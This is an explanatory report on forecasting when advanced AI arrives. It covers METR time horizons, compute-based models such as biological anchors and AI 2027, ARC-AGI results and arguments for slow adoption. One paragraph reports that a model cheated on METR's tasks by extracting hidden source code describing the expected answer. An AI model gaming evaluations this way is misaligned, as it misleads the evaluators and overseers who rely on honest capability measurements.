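Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The best models fail so few of the tasks that METR can hardly tell how far their abilities extend. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for people who failed a task and for task lengths estimated from few attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, a bias that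 remains untested.

Equal increases in the time a task takes humans may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore take a model from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. This effect probably exaggerated the speed of progress just after GPT-4. It can't explain the later growth from 1 hour in February 2025 to 5.3 hours that November, a doubling time of under four months, because all of that growth was above the 2-to-30-minute range.

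Cheating also makes capability hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such attempts, but it must then decide how to count them. A model that solved four of ten long tasks honestly, cheated on three and failed three would have a success rate of 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 57% if it leaves out the runs with cheating, and 70% if it counts them as successes. The right figure for capability is unclear, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

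### Why the trends cannot reach 2046

After twenty years of growth from March 2026, the horizon would be about 170 million work-years if the doubling time *d* is seven months, and about nine quadrillion if it is four months. This difference in *d* shifts the date when the horizon reaches one work-year by less than two years, but it changes the twenty-year result about fifty-million-fold.

Neither number means much, because the measure stops making sense long before 2046. The formula reaches 80,000 hours, about the length of a full career, in 2030 or 2033, and nobody could be timed on a longer task. METR also excludes jobs that people could easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. The ECI has no such ceiling, but it has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each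 step represents the same amount of improvement. The ECI could therefore rise in a straight line for years while improvement in the underlying ability sped up or slowed down.

Forecasters also cannot tell from the data when growth will end. METR sees no sign of slowing and finds that an exponential fits better than a straight line, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR warns that small differences in data from that early part lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. Growth in training compute has helped drive the trend and cannot continue at its recent pace forever, but AI that speeds up research could accelerate the trend.

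If the trend lasts another five years and carries over to ordinary desk work, the milestones that require only such work will probably arrive well before 2046. If it breaks first, forecasters can't date those milestones from its past slope, which contains no information about how long a plateau would last. A forecast for 2046 to 2076 therefore has to be based on a view of what drives progress and what could hold it back.

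## Models based on computing power and automated research

Some forecasters try to model the main drivers of AI progress, which are the computing power used to train systems and the research that makes better use of it. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now give central dates in the 2030s, and that no one has independently validated the influential ones.

### Cotra's biological anchors

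Most later models are based on one that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra, a researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She estimated when a project could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

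According to Epoch AI, Cotra began by asking how many arithmetic operations the training would take using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had gone into producing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared computers with the brain's processing speed, but Cotra also counted the computation needed for learning. She made six estimates, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

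| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
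| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumed about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. For the lifetime anchor, a direct calculation gave only 10²⁷ operations. Cotra raised this estimate partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because 10²⁷ implied that AlphaStar, a system that played a video game, had used nearly enough computation to be transformative.

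The three horizon anchors depend on how much experience a system needs before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model learning to predict the next word, but each lesson might take months for a model learning to run a company. The total computation is the number of lessons multiplied by the length of each lesson and by the operations performed per second of experience. Cotra called the length of a lesson her largest source of uncertainty.

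She then forecast how much computation a project could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

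Combining the two parts gives the probability, for each year, that a project can afford the training: 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Two years later she moved her median to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). One reason was that she had lowered her threshold to AI able to do most AI research, because she thought it would soon produce systems that could do everything else. She had also found that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was almost ten times too low.

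### A simplified case

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Effective computation then grows fifteenfold a year for five years, with larger runs contributing a factor of five and better algorithms a factor of three, and fourfold a year after that. The milestone arrives when effective computation reaches the amount needed.

| Operations needed, with 2025 algorithms | Years until a project can afford them | Date |
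|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 4 | 2029 |
| 10³⁵ | 9 | 2034 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 17 | 2042 |

A forecaster who knew the growth rates exactly would still not know whether to expect the milestone in 2029 or in 2042, because the computing power required is uncertain by a factor of a billion in this example. Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. Measuring the starting point better would help little. If the 2025 run were ten times smaller, the first date would move by ten months and the other two by twenty.

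### Why Cotra's date was probably too late

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the forecast's error to the assumed growth rate rather than the anchors. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI, actual growth was 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and prices. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved threefold a year.

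Cotra's main source for that 30% was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system has yet done. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

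In the simplified case, growth of 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold moves the date for 10³⁵ operations from 2033 to 2040. The growth rate matters a great deal too, but researchers could measure it as the years passed, while the number of operations required is still unknown. Correcting the growth rate makes the whole range of dates earlier but doesn't help identify the right anchor.

It is still hard to say whether the brain comparison predicts anything. The lifetime anchor has more or less failed. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the anchor's median, and nothing comparable to the Industrial Revolution has happened. Cotra had given this anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure is only weak evidence about the others.

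Astral Codex Ten considers the most plausible anchor to be a brain-sized network that needs hours to days of experience per lesson, and finds that using this anchor alone barely changes the model's dates. This means the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, but it doesn't test whether the middle anchor is correct. The corrected model's date of about 2030 doesn't test this either, because it agrees with other people's forecasts but has not yet been confirmed by events.

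The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find better methods first if existing ones would take until the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten sees no such change of method so far, but credits his argument that AI could arrive early in two ways. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He mainly meant Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper computing, but also the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had entered such rates as single values, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

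In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms of the method but still found it useful for setting limits. The evolution anchor suits this purpose because engineers can probably do better than a search as wasteful as evolution. But an upper limit on computation gives a latest date only if computation is what AI lacks. If today's methods cannot learn some necessary skill at any scale, having enough computing power for 10⁴¹ operations will not help.

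### Research that speeds itself up

Cotra's model projected progress in chips and algorithms as trends, without modelling the research behind them. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which progress depends on research effort, and AI can supply some of that effort. Its inputs are the computation needed for AI that can do all mental work, the smaller amount needed for AI that can do part of it, and how much progress extra research produces. As AI takes over more research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, making it possible to train AI that can take over still more. The model's outputs are a date for AGI and the length of the takeoff, the period between partial automation and far more capable AI.

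According to Astral Codex Ten, adding research feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

When AI automates AI research, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and it takes twelve months to double the efficiency of algorithms, after which AI does research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and at that rate any number of doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes fifteen months and the third almost nineteen, so progress slows down even though AI still helps.

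### AI 2027 and its equations

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this month-by-month scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading AI company, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, none of the authors had 2027 as their median. Todd describes it as their modal forecast, meaning the most likely date, which can be earlier than the median when there is a long tail of later possible dates.

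A model published with the scenario predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to the length each forecaster thought necessary, which was ten years for Lifland and a month and a half for his colleague Nikola. The model then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

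The most disputed part was the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation this implies:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*))

Here *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T* is the first doubling time and *α* is the fraction by which the doubling time shrinks with each doubling. With *T* at 4.5 months and *α* at 0.1, the horizon reaches 256 hours after 29 months and about 130 work-years after 39.5 months. It becomes infinite at *T*/*α*, or 45 months. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the horizon would take those 45 months to reach 256 hours.

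The curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. Even if it started at a nanosecond, it would pass any finite requirement, including a trillion years, before the end of 2029. A Reddit user made a similar change in the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder came out as 2035. This is a serious objection, because AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would be practically useless. The forecasters had also entered the 10% as a fixed number, with no allowance for error, although it was one of the most influential values in the model.

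In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted that a coding bug had made its median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months too early, and it paid titotal $500. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median on Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

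The group defended the curve itself and said it should have given superexponential growth more weight. It argued mainly that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. It also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

The first argument shows that growth must at some point become faster than exponential if AI is ever to match people on tasks of all lengths. It doesn't show that this had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%. At 2%, the curve becomes infinite after almost nineteen years. titotal concluded that people should not base major decisions on such models. The group replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition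 alone.

### The 2026 version

The group has since rebuilt the model around a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The next milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

The model projects effective computation, estimates how much of it an Automated Coder needs, and accounts for AI speeding up research as it takes over more of the programming. Running the model many times with different values produces a spread of dates. Estimating the Automated Coder's requirement is the hardest step. The group originally based it on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut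 his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses the leading company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the number of months to wait is

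*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

where *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would give and *d* is the doubling time in months. The table tries several values.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (full model's median) | 25 |
| 1.04 (lowest figure in a METR study) | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
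| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 |

Kokotajlo's values give an estimate of about spring 2028. The uplift needed has little effect on this estimate, but the wait could range from nine months to nearly four years depending on the present uplift.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, each more than a year earlier than his previous forecast. The later update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that slowed them down would make the dates later.

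Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when all three ways of estimating the requirement gave similar dates. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because all three methods use the same projection of effective computation and the same few people chose their values. The group also says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift values.

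### How the group graded its scenario

The AI Futures Project also compares events with *AI 2027* to estimate how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* concluded that, at the pace observed so far, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The group put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's in April 2026, and at 70 to 90% in the later update. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's uplift values imply.

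The rise from 65% may not mean that progress sped up, because the group dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power for the later grading. The result also depends on which measures the group includes and how it averages them. The group's largest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and it now thinks AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group thinks has not happened. The scenario was about right that the best Chinese models would be roughly half a year behind the leader.

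The early chapters of *AI 2027*, which mostly predict better programming agents, more investment and higher revenue, have received good grades for accuracy so far. Its distinctive claim is that AI research would speed up enormously once AI could do the programming, and nobody can test that until a company has an Automated Coder.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Estimates of present uplift vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported a median speed-up of 1.25 times with a model from September 2025, and an average of four times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If both figures are taken at face value, the gain in speed (uplift minus one) was doubling every two months. But the first survey covered 30 heavy users of Anthropic's programming tool, and the two results use different kinds of average. The AI Futures Project thinks employees probably overestimate the effect, though a constant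 bias would not explain the increase. METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Epoch AI used language models to estimate how much effort each contributor's daily output to the Codex software repository would have taken without AI. The share of days with unusually large output rose from 7.3% in late 2025 to 25.1% in spring 2026. Epoch AI does not claim that the estimates show what caused the change.

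Faster programming also speeds up research by less than it speeds up programming. METR (2026) illustrates this with a standard formula from economics. If researchers spend a share *β* of their time on code, and AI multiplies the amount of code they produce by *M*, research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. If they spend half their time on code and produce eight times as much of it, research output rises 2.8-fold. Even that assumes researchers can make good use of the extra code. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the other work still takes half of the original total time, coding takes a sixteenth of it instead of half, and research goes only 1.8 times as fast.

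Measurements of overall progress do not establish whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic's recent acceleration could come from this feedback or from catching up with rivals. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since 2024, but the rise should have become steeper if AI were already doubling the speed of progress across the whole field.

AI may be starting to speed up AI research more strongly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises its forecast for progress in 2026 from slightly slower than in 2025 to a good deal faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. A weak effect now is also compatible with the AI Futures forecasts, because if uplift is 2 and doubles on schedule, most of the increase to 20 comes in the last ten months.

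### Whether chips limit research

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. A company that replaced 1,000 researchers with a million AI workers would not have a thousand times as many chips, so much of the new workforce might be waiting for results.

How much automated research speeds up progress depends on how easily labour can replace computation. Suppose the two contribute equally, and a company gets a hundred times as much research labour with the same chips. Under METR's formula, which resembles the one the AI Futures Project uses for labour and computation, research output rises tenfold. If instead every result needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, and each originally took half the time, research can become at most twice as fast, however many AI workers the company adds.

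The same limit can stop research feedback from producing ever-faster progress. In the earlier example, doublings sped up because AI did twice as much research after each one, while the next needed only 1.5 times as much. Under METR's formula, with a fixed stock of chips, twice as much labour produces only 1.4 times as much research, so each doubling takes slightly longer than the last.

Researchers can partly get around the limit by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures model includes this skill as "research taste". Halstead reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at it on tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks may be easier than deciding which experiments are worth a month of a company's computing power. Some of the most important questions also concern how a method works at the largest scale, and small experiments can't always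 answer those.

### Growth in spending after 2030

Training runs have grown mainly because companies spend more on them. In the simplified case, where runs grow fivefold a year, spending has to rise almost fourfold a year if computation gets cheaper at Cotra's rate of about 1.3-fold a year. A run that cost $500 million in 2025 would cost about $100 billion in 2029 and $390 billion in 2030. Cotra limits spending to 1% of the largest economy's output, now roughly $300 billion, which it would reach just before 2030. If runs grow only 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, spending would reach the limit in 2031.

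The limit is a judgement based on past efforts such as the Manhattan Project, and companies or governments might exceed it if they expected a large enough return. But raising it from 1% to 10% of output would allow less than two more years of growth at the old rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise expected growth in computing power to start slowing in about 2029. In the AI Futures model, computing power and the human research workforce also grow more slowly in later years. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply on its website that this spreads the later part of its forecast over more years. Halstead, however, now expects more investment than the model assumes, because the AI Futures Project last updated those figures in December 2025.

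Once spending stops growing, cheaper chips and algorithms that improve threefold a year would still give fourfold annual growth, the slower rate in the simplified case. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers rely on a growing stock of chips to test new algorithms. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, as Cotra assumed, total growth would fall to about 1.7-fold a year.

| Operations needed | Fifteenfold growth continues | Fourfold after 2030 | 1.7-fold after 2030 |
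|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10³⁵ | 2032 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 2036 | 2042 | 2062 |

A slowdown after 2030 can delay the forecast date by 25 years if the computing requirement is high, but comes too late to affect it if the requirement is low. Of the nine dates, only 2062 falls between 2046 and 2076, and it requires a very large training run as well as slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms. Feedback from automated research would make that date earlier, unless the chip shortage that slowed progress also held back the AI researchers.

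## Arguments and evidence for slower change

Forecasts from computing-power models assume that today's methods, with enough computation and steady refinement, can learn everything a milestone requires. Some prominent researchers reject that assumption. Other writers accept that machines may soon be very capable but expect firms and governments to take decades to make full use of them. People often cite the same evidence for both views, although someone can hold either one without the other.

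### What present methods may lack

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text before it. Yann LeCun argues that no system that works this way can reach human-level intelligence. Sarma and colleagues summarise his case as being that such a system has no senses to connect its words to things, no internal model of how the world works, and no capacity to plan. A person carrying a full tray can imagine what would happen if she pushed a swing door with her elbow, and turn round to use her back instead. If LeCun is right, a language model can only produce sentences like those people have written about trays and doors.

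LeCun's proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn by observing the world and predict an abstract description of what comes next. Watching a car approach a junction, it would try to predict whether the car will turn, but not how every leaf on the trees behind it will move. A language model that entered an unfamiliar environment, worked out how things there behave, and used that knowledge to plan several steps ahead would count against LeCun's view.

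LeCun's objection is compatible with an early date for human-level AI. In October 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. A decade from then is 2034, earlier than the median date for HLMI in every round of AI Impacts' survey.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to learn new tasks. A machine can become skilled at almost anything given enough examples, so Chollet measures intelligence by how little experience a learner needs. By this measure, someone who plays a new card game sensibly after three hands has shown more intelligence than a program that plays better after ten million games. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he credits falling computing costs for most of the breakthroughs of the 2010s, and thinks the focus on ever-larger models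 blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to look for an AI that masters unfamiliar tasks with as little practice as people need. Finding one would count against the view that present systems lack this ability.

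Gary Marcus's main objection is that language models are unreliable. They can solve a very hard problem and then fail an easy one, and he thinks people mistake their fluency for understanding. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says developers have promised for 25 years that a little more data would fix such faults. He also argues that the scaling laws, which relate performance to data and computing power, are only observed regularities and have already begun to fade. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since 2024, which seems to conflict with his claim that they are fading, but companies have also changed their training methods, so scale may not explain all of the rise.

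Marcus said in *GPT-5* that he would have been impressed in August 2025 if users had gone a week without finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors" in the new model. This is a loose test, since a large enough crowd will find errors in anything. A better test would be whether the system rarely makes serious mistakes on ordinary, open-ended work that nobody had prepared it for.

A shortage of training text could also slow progress. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Model-generated text may or may not be an adequate substitute.

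### The ARC-AGI tests

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small game environments. Players get no instructions, so they must find out what each control does, guess the goal and then reach it. Later levels add complications. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved every environment, while every leading model scored below 1%.

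| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | Over 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% to 5%. When OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, Chollet called it "a surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples, and a version using 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasoned at length before answering. Chollet may therefore have been right that pretraining alone had stalled, but the industry soon found something to add to it.

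The ARC-AGI-3 figures need more care, because the test also measures efficiency. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6%. A fairly small improvement in play can therefore raise the score a lot. A system would get 62.7% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the human standard, or if it matched the standard on 63% of equally weighted levels and failed the rest.

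GPT-6 Astra also has two sets of results. In the Standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself during the game. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses the record when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

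| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard set-up.

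Under the Standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, an eightfold rise. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which did not come from that set-up. The higher score seems more relevant for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

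Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the Provider Adapter is proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. This makes it unsuitable for ranking companies, but the result is still legitimate. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one environment, using software that people had written specially for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That software supplied a strategy, whereas the Provider Adapter supplies only memory, which was not enough for earlier models to score highly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes much the same change for Sol, and tripling Sol's score of 7.8% gives only about 23%.

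Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten first-time players, which The Decoder describes as the standard for scoring. Even so, the result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people.

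Astra is much less efficient with money. That run cost $17,332, enough to buy almost a thousand completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers.

### How far the objections survive

Chollet accepted the results. Before Astra, he had told Fast Company that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Alberto's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Chollet called the model a step change. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

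The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards. But this makes the test one-sided, since low scores were evidence of a gap between machines and people, while high scores do not show that the gap has closed. Astra's results refute the claim that present systems cannot learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people, at least for small games with fixed rules. Chollet's objection can now apply only to the other skills that people learn. The results barely test his claim about pretraining, because outsiders know little about how OpenAI trained Astra.

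Astra's notes are the evidence hardest to reconcile with LeCun's view. In one game, the model recorded the lengths of several moving parts, listed the position of the control for each, and wrote out the order in which to extend and shorten them. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. They describe an environment that Astra had not seen before, and Astra used them to plan. It is now hard to argue that systems developed from language models cannot model a new environment and use that model to plan. LeCun's point about the senses still holds, because a game with a few controls and no chance events is far simpler than the kitchens in which robots have to work.

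Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive. He has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses explicit symbols to represent the world, and he considered Astra's notes "extraordinarily" vindicating. He may be right that AI lacked such symbols, but if so, OpenAI added them without the long detour that many people expected. A critic can therefore be right about what AI lacks without giving any reason to expect a long wait. It's also unclear how much Astra uses symbols internally. ARC Prize describes a shorthand that Astra invents as it plays, which may reveal little about how the model works.

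Marcus called the robustness of this ability the key question and predicted many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC-AGI-3 can't test that prediction, but other results give it some support. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. In late November, Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a newer version solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. This is one blogger's judgement of a new release, but Zvi generally expects fast progress, so he has no obvious reason to favour Marcus's view.

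Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop a definition of AGI but now refers to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The complaint about his use of the term is reasonable, but neither it nor the ARC results affect his claim about reliability, which he was making before Astra.

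These results weaken the argument that a missing ability will hold AI back for decades. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for more than four years, but scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to over 90% in about fourteen months, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score passed 60% within six months of that test's launch. Companies had more reason to work on such puzzles once the tests became famous, so other weaknesses may last longer. Still, anyone who expects a delay until after 2046 because machines cannot handle unfamiliar problems now needs to say which kinds of problem they mean. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI, but the survey came out before almost all of this progress.

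Alberto concludes that laboratory tests are no longer a useful measure of AI, and that only its effect on the real world is. That effect depends on how capable AI is, but also on how quickly people adopt it.

### Why capable systems may spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They do not deny that AI will transform society. They expect it to do so in roughly the way that electricity and the internet did, over decades, because people and institutions have to change before a new method has much effect. In slides for a presentation on the essay's argument, Narayanan separates the process into stages and matches each with its own kind of evidence:

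| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software personalised to each user | Economic statistics |

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about invention, not adoption. Even if a model can read medical scans as well as a specialist, a company still has to build a product that works with hospital computers, a regulator has to approve it, and hospitals have to decide who is liable for its mistakes and what their radiologists will do instead. A better model shortens few of these steps. The technology publisher O'Reilly wrote in a sympathetic response that the tempo of change "isn’t set by the pace of innovation but rather by the pace of adoption".

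Factory electrification shows why a new technology can take decades to raise productivity. Many owners first replaced the steam engine that drove all their machines with one large electric motor, and gained little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work. This change required new buildings, managers and habits. If a capability appeared in 2030 and spread as slowly as factory electrification, which took two to four decades, its full effect on productivity would appear between 2050 and 2070.

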